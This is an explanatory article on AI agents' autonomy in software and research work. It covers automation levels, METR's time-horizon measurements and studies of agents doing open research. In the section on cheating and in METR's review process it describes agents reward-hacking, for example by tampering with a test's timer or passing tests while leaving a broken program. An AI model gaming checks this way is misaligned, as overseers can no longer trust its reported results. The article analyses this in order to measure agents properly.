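# Can AI systems do hours of work without human judgment? What people still decide in AI-assisted development

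## What does it mean for an AI system to do a task without human judgment?

An AI agent is an AI model that repeatedly uses tools, such as a code editor and a terminal, to work towards a goal. A person can ask an agent to fix a fault in a program or add a feature to a website, leave it running, and come back to finished code. At some AI companies this is now an ordinary way to write software. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026.

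Making software involves more than writing code. Someone also decides what to build, defines success, corrects mistakes and chooses whether to keep the result. Human judgment here means a person's choice of goal, method or standard, or their verdict on a result, whether before, during or after the agent's work. Strictly, an agent does a task without human judgment only if nobody makes any such choice or verdict. An agent that runs all afternoon while its user is in meetings works without human judgment only in the much weaker sense that nobody steps in during the run.

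### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to a program, called a scaffold, that runs the commands the model writes and feeds the results back as new input. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for the company's coding agent, divides the agent's work into three phases that blend into one another: gathering context, taking action and verifying results.

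Suppose a user reports that an export button has stopped working. The model writes a command to search the project for the code behind the button, and the scaffold runs the search and returns the matching files. The model reads them, identifies a likely cause, edits a few lines and runs the project's tests. If a test fails, the scaffold adds the error message to the model's input and the model tries another edit. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle of calling tools and receiving results until the task is complete.

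The model usually decides when a task is finished. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide to setting up agent loops, Claude stops working on an ordinary request when it judges the task complete or needs more context. That judgment can be wrong. The developer decides which tools the agent has, what it may do without asking, and how much it may spend.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a harder case. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, the long computations that produce a model. An engineer gave Claude the problem, some text and access to the computing cluster, and Claude worked out how to investigate. It went through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, isolated the debugging flag that triggered the crash, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix.

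### Task length, running time and human time

Claude took about two hours on that fault, and Anthropic estimated that the same work would take a person two to three days. Reports about agents often give only one such number without making clear whether it is the agent's time or a person's.

A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. For most of its test tasks, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, measures this by paying professionals to attempt the task and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. A few very slow attempts distort this mean less than they would an ordinary average. The newsletter Understanding AI cites a METR task that involves speeding up a Python tool for testing financial trades by writing custom code for graphics chips, without losing any of the tool's functions. Human programmers needed about eight hours to do it.

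This number also depends on who does the work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the people whose times it uses to new hires or freelance contractors, who start with little knowledge of the project. Someone who had worked on the trading tool for years might well need less than eight hours.

Running time is how long the agent works. It differs from METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so their running time is usually shorter than the task length. It can also be much longer. An agent might spend days on a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems, and METR would still count them as one-hour tasks because they do not depend on each other.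 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest round of capability tests.

Human time is the time a person spends writing the request, answering the agent's questions and reading the result. It does not shrink in proportion to the other two. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company ran for six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. For the crashing training jobs, Anthropic reported the task length and the running time but not the engineer's own time, so it is unclear how much work remained for a person.

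A person can exercise a lot of judgment in very little time. For example, someone may need thirty seconds to decide that a feature should not exist.

### Judgment before, during and after the work

Before an agent starts, people choose the goal, write the specification and often decide how to test for success. How much they decide in advance varies. Anthropic compares this range to the stages of a career. A junior employee is told to repair the export button, a more experienced one is given a goal such as finding out why the network slows under load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic says its staff can now give Claude goals without having to supply a method, but that Claude's judgment about which goals to choose still has large gaps.

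A test that someone writes in advance is also a form of human judgment. When the agent runs the test hours later, it applies a standard that a person set. This matters most for verifiable tasks, those whose success a program can check, because a person can make nearly all of the judgments at the start and then leave the agent to work.

During the work, people exercise judgment through interventions and permissions. A person intervenes by correcting the agent, redirecting it or taking over. Permissions determine what the agent may access or change, and a person can set them once at the start or decide on each request as the agent makes it. Some companies also run monitors, which are automated systems that read an agent's actions and block or flag some of them. When a monitor blocks an action, no person makes that decision at that moment, although people chose what the monitor should look for.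 If a run has no interventions, the agent may have needed no help, or nobody may have been watching.

After the work is done, a person reviews the change by reading it or trying it out, decides whether to accept it, and decides whether to release it to customers. Chan, Padarath and colleagues, who study the automation of AI research, expect that growing use of AI could similarly shift human effort towards verifying that experiments were properly designed and run.

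In METR's tests, nobody interrupts the agent during a run, but people exercise judgment before and after it. People first have to make the tasks self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can score. The agent then works through many steps, up to a time limit. Afterwards, METR searches the runs for reward hacks, cases where an agent obtained the score without properly doing the task, and several human reviewers check the suspicious runs and decide the final scores. Similarly, in a research project that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents spent 800 cumulative hours on an open problem in AI safety and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

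### Six levels of automation

There are many arrangements between a person typing every line and an agent that needs nobody. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, rates individual tasks in AI research and development on a scale from 0 to 5 in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Anthropic has adopted this scale, writing the levels as AL0 to AL5, for its Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's own research and development falls at each level.

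| Level | Name | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | Adds nothing | Everything |
| AL1 | Marginal | Helps occasionally with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | The work, in the same way as before |
| AL2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
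| AL4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the output |
| AL5 | Autonomous | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective". Two raters could most easily disagree about the boundary between AL3 and AL4, because there is no sharp line between close direction and supervision. AL4 still involves human judgment by definition, since someone makes the request and someone approves the output.

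Epoch AI reads AL5 more loosely than Anthropic does. Epoch AI rates one task at a time, so an agent could reach AL5 on monitoring training runs while people decided what to train. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Anthropic describes an AL5 system as one that identifies a problem, determines what work it needs, develops and tests a solution and deploys it, all without human involvement. The company said in September 2026 that Claude had not reached this level in any area it measured.

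### One feature at three levels

The table lists who makes each decision when a team adds a like button to a discussion website at AL2, AL3 and AL4. The site's owners want a running count under each post, a notification to the post's writer and some protection against fake accounts.

| Decision | AL2 | AL3 | AL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to have a like button | Person | Person | Person |
| The rules, such as whether users can undo a like | Person | Person | Person sets some, agent fills in the rest |
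| How to store and count the likes | Person | Person, from options the agent offers | Agent |
| How to write the code | Person, with suggestions from the AI | Agent, one piece at a time | Agent |
| What to test | Person | Person, and the agent writes the tests | Mostly the agent |
| What to do when a test fails | Person | Person, after the agent's diagnosis | Agent |
| Whether the result is good enough | Person | Person | Person |
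| Whether to release it | Person | Person | Person |

At AL2, the programmer writes the feature and the AI completes some of the functions. At AL3, she asks the AI for the database change and reads it, asks for the button and reads that, then connects the two. At AL4, she writes a paragraph describing the feature and does something else while the AI builds it.

Some invented numbers illustrate the AL4 case. The task length is two working days, the agent runs for three hours, and the programmer spends ten minutes on the request and forty on the review. A usage log would show a three-hour session with no interventions. But the programmer chose the feature and most of its rules before the session began, and she could still have rejected all of the agent's work after it ended.

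The agent also made choices that nobody deliberately assigned to it. Suppose the request did not mention whether users may like their own posts. The agent allows it and writes a test to confirm that the button works on a user's own posts, and the test passes. If the programmer notices this during the review, she decides then. Otherwise, the agent's choice becomes the site's policy, and the record still shows that a person approved it.

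### Approval and oversight

So having a person at the end of the process doesn't show that the person was in control. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research and development as the extent to which people understand the process and exercise informed control over it to get the outcomes they want. Oversight requires both understanding and control, so a programmer who approves the like button without reading the change doesn't have it. Neither does a colleague who reads every line but has no power to stop the release.

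Oversight can therefore vary independently of the automation level. Of two teams working at AL4, one may have a reviewer who knows the codebase well, while the other's reviewer no longer does. Chan and colleagues argue that automation could improve oversight, because agents leave extensive logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's, and free up time that researchers could spend on checking. But it could also weaken oversight, because people who stop doing the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. One Anthropic employee, quoted in *When AI builds itself*, wrote of days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Chan and colleagues call the difference between necessary and achieved oversight the "oversight gap."

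### Acceleration and running the development loop

The like button was one pass through a cycle that developers repeat. They decide what to build, design it, build it, run it, analyse what happened and decide what to build next. AI research follows the same cycle, with experiments in place of features.

Acceleration means people get work done faster with AI while still directing this loop. The AI may work at AL4 on most of the building and running, but people choose what each pass is for and have enough oversight to change course based on what they learn. AI runs the loop itself when it chooses each pass based on its analysis of the last one and also sets the standard for judging the result. If the website's owners went away for a month, agents under acceleration would finish the tasks they had and stop. If AI ran the loop, it would analyze how visitors used the like button, perhaps decide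 to order posts by popularity, build that, and then start another pass.

A high automation level across many tasks does not meet the second condition, because the ratings apply to tasks one by one and people may still decide what to do next. A large speed-up does not meet it either. Anthropic says of its own work that even if Claude never became good at choosing problems, staff who spent their time setting direction while Claude did the rest would each steer far more work than before. One can object that choosing the problems matters most, but Anthropic replies that most progress in AI is incremental and consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That disagreement is about how much AI can speed up the work while people still set the direction.

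Research at Anthropic seems to have accelerated strongly. METR spent August to October 2026 examining the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR estimated the company was improving its models at close to twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the gain to AI use. Staff told METR that research still advanced mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

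## How long a task can AI systems complete alone in tests?

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much an AI agent can do on its own. According to press accounts of METR's 20 November 2026 update, leading agents can now finish test tasks that would take a person about a working week. GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, could finish tasks that would take a person about four minutes.

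The significance of "a working week" depends on how METR estimates it. The tasks are mostly software work that a program can score. METR's headline figure is for a 50 percent success rate, so an agent fails as often as it succeeds on tasks of that length.

### From timed people to a curve

METR starts with tasks that take people from a few seconds to many hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the measure, used 170 such tasks. People had up to eight hours for each attempt, and a task's length was the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times.

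An agent then attempts the same tasks, and METR records how often it succeeds on each. Success usually falls as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results, which is an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so the step from one hour to two counts the same as the step from ten hours to twenty. Its formula is:

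p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h is the 50 percent horizon. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is one half. The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR calculates a confidence interval for the horizon by repeatedly drawing random samples from its results, refitting the curve, and measuring how much the horizon changes. It then plots each leading model's horizon against the model's release date. If the points lie near a straight line on a logarithmic scale, horizons are doubling at a steady rate, and the slope gives the doubling time.

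### A worked example from 2025

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, is now an older example, but its figures illustrate the formula well. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives the model's 50 percent horizon as 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR's more exact figure was 289 minutes, and the model's 80 percent horizon was 27 minutes.

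Those two numbers are enough to find b. At 80 percent the odds of success are four to one, so b times the difference between ln 289 and ln 27 must equal ln 4. That gives 1.386 divided by 2.371, or about 0.58. The formula then predicts the agent's success at any other length:

| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
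| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

With this slope, the odds of success fall by about a third each time task length doubles. Because this decline is gentle, the agent still has a fair chance on tasks much longer than its horizon and fails quite often on tasks much shorter than its horizon.

For someone who wants to leave an agent alone and can accept one failure in five, the relevant horizon for Opus 4.5 is 27 minutes rather than 289. On the same curve, the horizon falls to about seven minutes at 90 percent success and about two minutes at 95 percent. At 99 percent it is seven seconds, which is not a realistic description of the model and mostly shows that the formula shouldn't be pushed that far. At very high success rates, a handful of faulty tasks or badly worded instructions can determine the result.

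That is a good reason to prefer 50 percent as the headline number, since the data usually determine the middle of the curve more precisely than its ends. But the 50 percent figure doesn't show the curve's slope, b. Another agent with the same 289-minute horizon and a b of 1 would have an 80 percent horizon of 72 minutes, nearly three times Opus 4.5's. It would be a better choice than Opus 4.5 for unattended half-hour jobs, but less likely to complete a two-day job, which either agent would probably fail.

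The S-shape is also an assumption. The fitted curve for Opus 4.5 drops from 95 percent success on two-minute tasks to 79 percent on half-hour tasks. If an agent's real success rate hardly changed over that range, the curve's slope would come mainly from much shorter and much longer tasks, and where it crossed 80 percent would be close to arbitrary. The 80 percent horizon therefore depends more on the choice of curve, even though it is the more useful of the two for unattended work.

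### Where the old tasks ran out

The 2025 paper found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) lists horizons of about 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

By then METR was running short of tasks that were hard enough. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original horizons had mostly taken people eight hours or less. In January, METR (2026) had moved to a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, of which 31 were eight hours or longer. When it re-estimated 14 models on the new set, most of the horizons fell within the old confidence intervals, and Opus 4.5's rose from 289 minutes to 320. The estimated doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, less than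 half the long-run figure, although the trend was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

A month later, the larger set also had few tasks hard enough to measure Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the model's estimated 12 hours. David Rein of METR warned on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cotra, who also works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks in the set that were estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably.

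The interval extends so far upwards because METR needs failures to find an upper limit. If an agent passes most of the hardest tasks, its horizon might be just beyond them or far beyond them, and the results would look much the same. If Opus 4.6 had the same slope as in the worked example, METR would need tasks of about 128 hours, or three working weeks, to see it fail four times out of five, and almost no tasks in the set were close to that long.

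METR's next measurement, in May 2026, had the same problem. It put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least 16 hours", but METR describes any measurement above 16 hours on that set of tasks as unreliable. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the same model a horizon of about four hours at 80 percent success. The apparent speed-up in early 2026 therefore rests partly on measurements that METR could not make with any precision. Lee concluded in April that the speed-up might be real or might be a statistical artefact.

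### The update of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues write in the title of METR's update that capabilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks in the tests. Some are estimated to be far longer than those in the original set, and others are more open-ended.

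On the checkable tasks, the growth has continued. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal takes both figures from another outlet, The Information, and gives neither a confidence interval nor a success rate, though METR's headline horizons normally use a 50 percent success rate. The one-week figure is therefore best read as a rough estimate.

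The figure fits the older series, but almost any plausible result would have. Astra came out about seven months after Opus 4.6. Starting from the 12 hours estimated for Opus 4.6 and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would have reached about 46 hours in that time. Starting from the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 would give 20 hours, and starting from the high end would give more than 250.

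In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March she thought 24 hours was far too low and guessed over 100. A horizon of one working week in November is well above her first guess but well below her second.

A doubling time of 3.6 months means growth of about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold for a doubling time of seven months. If the faster rate holds, measuring next year's best agent will require tasks about ten times as long as this year's, and longer tasks take a lot of work to build. Timing five people on a 40-hour task takes 200 hours of skilled work, and anyone who fails adds nothing to the estimate of the task's length. METR would have to repeat this for dozens of tasks, then do it again less than four months later for tasks twice as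 long.

The speed may also be specific to this kind of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies can train models on such problems by having a program check each answer and rewarding the correct ones, which is much harder when there is no agreed correct answer. Results were much weaker on METR's own more open-ended tasks, where recognising success takes judgment.

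### When the agent cheats

Reward hacks can also distort the horizon. For example, an agent asked to make a program run faster might tamper with the clock that the test uses to measure running time. METR's reviewers have to decide how to count such a run, and with long tasks their decision can change the horizon more than a new model does.

Suppose an agent attempts ten 16-hour tasks. It completes four honestly, gets a passing score on three by cheating, and fails the other three. Counting the cheating runs as successes gives a success rate of 70 percent. Counting them as failures gives 40 percent, and leaving them out gives four out of seven, or 57 percent. With the slope from the worked example, the same ten runs imply a horizon of 68 hours, 8 hours or 26 hours, depending on which of these methods is used.

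Counting cheating as success measures how well the agent can satisfy a scoring program. Leaving it out is an attempt to measure what the agent can do honestly, but agents may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest, so dropping those tasks would overstate their ability. Counting it as failure may underestimate an agent that could have done the work properly.

For unattended work, it is sensible to count a run as a failure if the agent passes the tests but leaves a broken program. A programmer who returns to that result is worse off than if the agent had reported that it failed, because she has to discover the problem herself. The scoring choice also matters more as time horizons grow, because the tests include few very long tasks and a small number of disputed runs can determine the estimate at the top end.

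### How firm are the human times?

Every time horizon depends on how long the tasks take people. Of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 at eight hours or longer, only five had measured human times, and METR relied on estimates for the rest. These long tasks determine the newest models' horizons.

The measured times also have problems. METR averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out people who ran out of time or gave up but would have finished eventually. This makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and so makes agents look less capable. The testers' unfamiliarity with the code has the opposite effect, making tasks look longer and agents more capable. Naam estimates that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster than such a tester, so a task at METR's 40-hour mark might take that expert half a working day.

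In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticizes the human sample as an exceedingly small and biased group of METR's peers. He thinks that, because of this and the artificial tasks, we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

That goes too far, because errors in the human times do not all affect the chart in the same way. If every task really took an expert a tenth of METR's figure, all the horizons would be a tenth as long, but they would still double at the same rate. A tenfold error equals 3.3 doublings, or about a year at the pace reported in November. Predictions of when agents would reach a given level would therefore be off by about a year, provided the trend continued, but the same error could badly mislead someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone now.

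An error that changes with task length would distort the growth rate more. Suppose METR's estimates are about right for one-hour tasks but twice too high for 40-hour ones. The newest models would then appear to have gained a doubling that never happened. This is hard to rule out because so few of the long tasks have measured times, so the most recent part of the trend is less trustworthy than the earlier years.

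### Text tasks from many other jobs

Task length hardly mattered in a test very different from METR's. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) asked people with experience in a wide range of jobs to rate AI output on tasks from their own line of work. METR's curve, by contrast, falls steeply enough that length looks like the main thing that makes a task hard for an AI system.

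The researchers began with O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to select the tasks on which a language model might save at least 10 percent of the time, and wrote specific examples of each. More than 40 models produced answers. Workers estimated how long each task would normally take and rated the answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see them. A score of 7 or more meant the manager would accept the work without edits as at least "minimally sufficient". The preliminary results cover over 3,000 tasks and more than 17,000 ratings.

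About 60 percent of the answers reached that standard. Making a task ten times longer lowered the predicted rate by only 7.6 percentage points, from 60 percent to about 52. If the rate fell as steeply with task length as Claude Opus 4.5's does on METR's tasks, the same change would lower it from 60 percent to 28.

The paper's title comes from this difference. With a steep curve, progress is like a crashing wave, and AI goes from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding within a short period. With a flat curve, progress is like a rising tide, and AI gets gradually better at short and long tasks together. Newer models in the study improved by about the same amount at every task length, as in a rising tide. Larger models beat smaller ones from the same period mainly on short tasks.

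The slope stayed about the same when the researchers controlled for the model and the occupation, so mixing strong and weak models does not fully explain the flat curve. Mixing different jobs does not fully explain it either. The researchers could not distinguish the slope from zero in about three quarters of the job families, and even the steepest family had a gentler slope than Opus 4.5 had on METR's tasks.

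The disagreement has several possible causes. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the slope could reflect how many steps in a task depend on earlier ones. A programming error in the first hour may ruin everything after it, while a weak second paragraph in a report leaves the other paragraphs usable. Their data collection may also have flattened the curve. Workers estimated task times instead of measuring them, and random errors in those estimates make the effect of length look smaller than it is. Ratings of what an imagined manager would accept are also noisier than pass-or-fail tests, and a worker who skims a long document may miss faults that a program would catch.

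Success also depends heavily on the standard of quality. On a one-hour task, the chance of a minimally sufficient answer is a little under two thirds and the chance of a superior one is a little over a quarter, based on the paper's fitted curves. Success rates varied by field too, from 47 percent in legal work to 73 percent for the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair.

With a curve this flat, the time horizon is a poor measure of progress. By the study's estimates, the 50 percent horizon of leading models rose from three or four hours to a week between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, doubling every 3.8 months. Although this resembles METR's result, a small improvement in success rate lengthens the horizon much more on a flat curve than on a steep one. If success on tasks at the old horizon rose from 50 to 55 percent, the horizon would grow more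 than fourfold on this curve, but by about 40 percent on the curve for Opus 4.5.

The failure rate in the same data halved only every 2.4 to 3.2 years. This number is more useful for someone deciding whether to stop checking an AI's work. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 80 to 95 percent on most of these tasks by 2029, counting work that is only just good enough as a success, and they treat this as a fast scenario. The newest models they tested were from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so today's success rates are probably higher.

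### What many hours means for unattended work

A horizon of about 40 hours supports the claim that an agent working without help will succeed about half the time on a well-specified software task that would take a skilled newcomer to the project a working week, if a program checks the result. A few years ago, agents needed help within minutes. They no longer lose track of their work after a few steps.

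The usefulness of a 50 percent success rate depends mostly on how hard the work is to check. If a reliable test exists, that rate can be very useful, because the agent can try again. Five independent attempts would produce at least one success 97 percent of the time. In practice, attempts are not independent, because some tasks are beyond the agent's ability. Opus 4.6 never solved five of the 19 long tasks that Cotra counted, and more attempts may not have changed that. It solved another ten only some of the time, and retries should help a lot with those.

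Without such a test, someone has to read each attempt to work out whether it is correct. If an agent succeeds on half its tasks, the user does not know which ones it got wrong. The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of tasks. If an agent does five half-hour tasks in a row with an 80 percent chance of getting each one right, the chance that all five are right is only about a third, so a person who checks nothing until the evening will usually find a mistake.

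The horizon also applies only to tasks like those in the test. Witkin quotes METR's account of how its tasks differ from real ones. A program must be able to score them, which leaves less room for value judgments. They involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with, few require using a limited resource efficiently, and very few penalize a mistake. A week of real software work has most of these complications. The agent may need an answer from another team, or may delete something that nobody can restore. For the messier work inside AI companies, Naam puts the 80 percent horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI.

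An agent with a 40-hour horizon can't necessarily replace an employee for a week. An employee who has worked on a project for a year knows which requests to question, and METR's ready-made tasks never require that.

Cotra doubts that the measure will stay meaningful for even longer tasks. A one-hour bug is hard to divide between several people because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A project that takes months usually consists of many smaller jobs, which companies already split between people. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a team of them might be able to continue indefinitely, with some agents dividing up the project and others doing the pieces. On that view, a two-week horizon would not differ in any important way from a two-year one.

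Cotra thinks dividing a long project into separate pieces probably won't fully work, because projects benefit when everyone involved has a sense of the whole project. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that sense to complete it might itself take two months.

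## How well do they do when success takes judgment to recognise?

AI systems do much worse when a person has to decide whether the result is any good. Agents can reportedly finish some week-long software tasks. But when METR had models design new tests of AI systems for its November 2026 update, its staff found none of the designs useful. In another experiment, two agents each spent six days on an open research question, and expert reviewers rejected both of their papers.

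### Why checkable tasks flatter AI systems

Companies train models to write code partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that score well. A program can test code and return a score in seconds, so the company can repeat the cycle a huge number of times. According to Newsroom America, this kind of training is harder when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as it is when choosing a new research direction. Two experts may disagree about whether a direction is promising, and may need a year to find out who was right.

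The gains in 2025 fit this explanation. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that models trained to reason through reinforcement learning had improved most where answers are easy to verify. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take mathematicians hours or days, had risen from about 10 percent in January to about 25 percent. Most of this progress had not required larger training runs.

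Test designers also prefer answers that a program can check, because they can run the test cheaply on every new model. Naam calls this a selection bias towards cut-and-dried tasks. Lee points out that in real workplaces, people may disagree about whether someone did a task well even after it is finished.

Suppose half of a researcher's tasks are checkable and half need judgment, and an agent's success rate rises from 40 to 90 percent on the checkable half but stays at 10 percent on the rest. The agent would score 90 percent on a test made up entirely of checkable tasks, but would succeed on only half of the researcher's tasks.

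Agents' success depends on more than how easily their work can be checked. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update on the company's use of coding agents, reports that the agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs. They succeeded on only 25 percent when writing code for the systems that run finished models, although code is usually easier to test than most work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives a rate of 69 percent for communication tasks, whose quality people usually have to judge. It also lists research judgment and experiment planning among the agents' remaining weaknesses.

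### METR's judgment tasks

For METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgment and are relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations (tests of what an AI system can do), and METR's researchers scored the designs. A good evaluation must measure an important ability, be hard enough that current models fail part of it, and leave no easy way to cheat. A program can check whether an evaluation's code runs, but not whether the evaluation is useful.

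Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Both can be true only if a design can clear the bar without being useful to METR. For example, a model might produce a competent evaluation of something METR already knows how to measure.

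It is hard to know how much weight to give the first result without knowing how many designs METR's staff rejected. If they rejected ten, the models might still be able to produce a useful design about a quarter of the time and have been unlucky. If they rejected a hundred, the models' true rate of useful designs is unlikely to be above about 3 percent. It would also help to know how often the staff find human researchers' proposals useful, since experts reject many of each other's ideas.

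In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) may have used the same material two months earlier, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. One of the five tasks in that test was Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which uses a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. In a task like this, someone might read the claim that a perfect copy of a person would be the same person, then rate the objection that the two could later lead different lives.

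No program can calculate the correct rating for that objection, so the standard has to come from people's judgments. A low score could therefore mean that the model reasons badly, or that its ratings are defensible but differ from those people's. The result still matters for unattended research, because an agent that cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one will struggle to detect errors in its own reasoning.

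### Two open research questions

METR's tasks cover small parts of a researcher's job. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole projects, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to review what it produced. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

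They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. One, from a team at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other, with a lead author at the University of Toronto, was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data no longer resembles what such a model learned from.

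Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. It had six days, $3,000 of model usage, credits for using graphics chips, its own virtual computer and full web access. It could delegate work to other agents, including one that acted as a conference referee and saw only the finished paper and a review form. It could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing services. The researchers wrote the research questions without hinting at promising approaches.

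The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, collected outside reviews by web and email, and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, one agent found and fixed the fault. Of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

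People intervened three times. They fixed a bug in OpenClaw, extended the five-day deadline by 24 hours, and asked for a more readable rewrite. The last two involved judgment about the research itself, because someone had to decide that the papers deserved more time and that the writing was too hard to follow.

The original authors then scored the papers as if for the conference:

| Criterion | Personas paper | Tables paper |
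|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The reviewers objected most to the research design. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, found its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand".

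Both agents started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the ones the authors had first considered, but gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after testing them on small or artificial datasets. A small test can easily miss a real effect, so an agent that drops an idea after such a test has learned very little about whether the idea works. Suppose a new method raises accuracy from 70 to 80 percent. With 20 examples for each method, a standard statistical test would detect the improvement only about one time in nine. With 300 examples each, it would do so about four times in five.

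A shortage of resources doesn't explain this. The personas agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours, and both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent. They also ignored simple instructions, and both papers ran over the conference's nine-page limit.

The agents also had good criticism available. The AI referee never accepted a draft, and its last reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, including the one about generalising from a few failed signals. But it listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as equally important. They narrowed their claims and added caveats, but they needed better experiments. One of the outside services recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports.

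Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers look stronger. The agents dropped even their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. The reviewers also found a few minor results interesting. One was that training a model on only the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more broadly, although training on the harmful answers themselves can.

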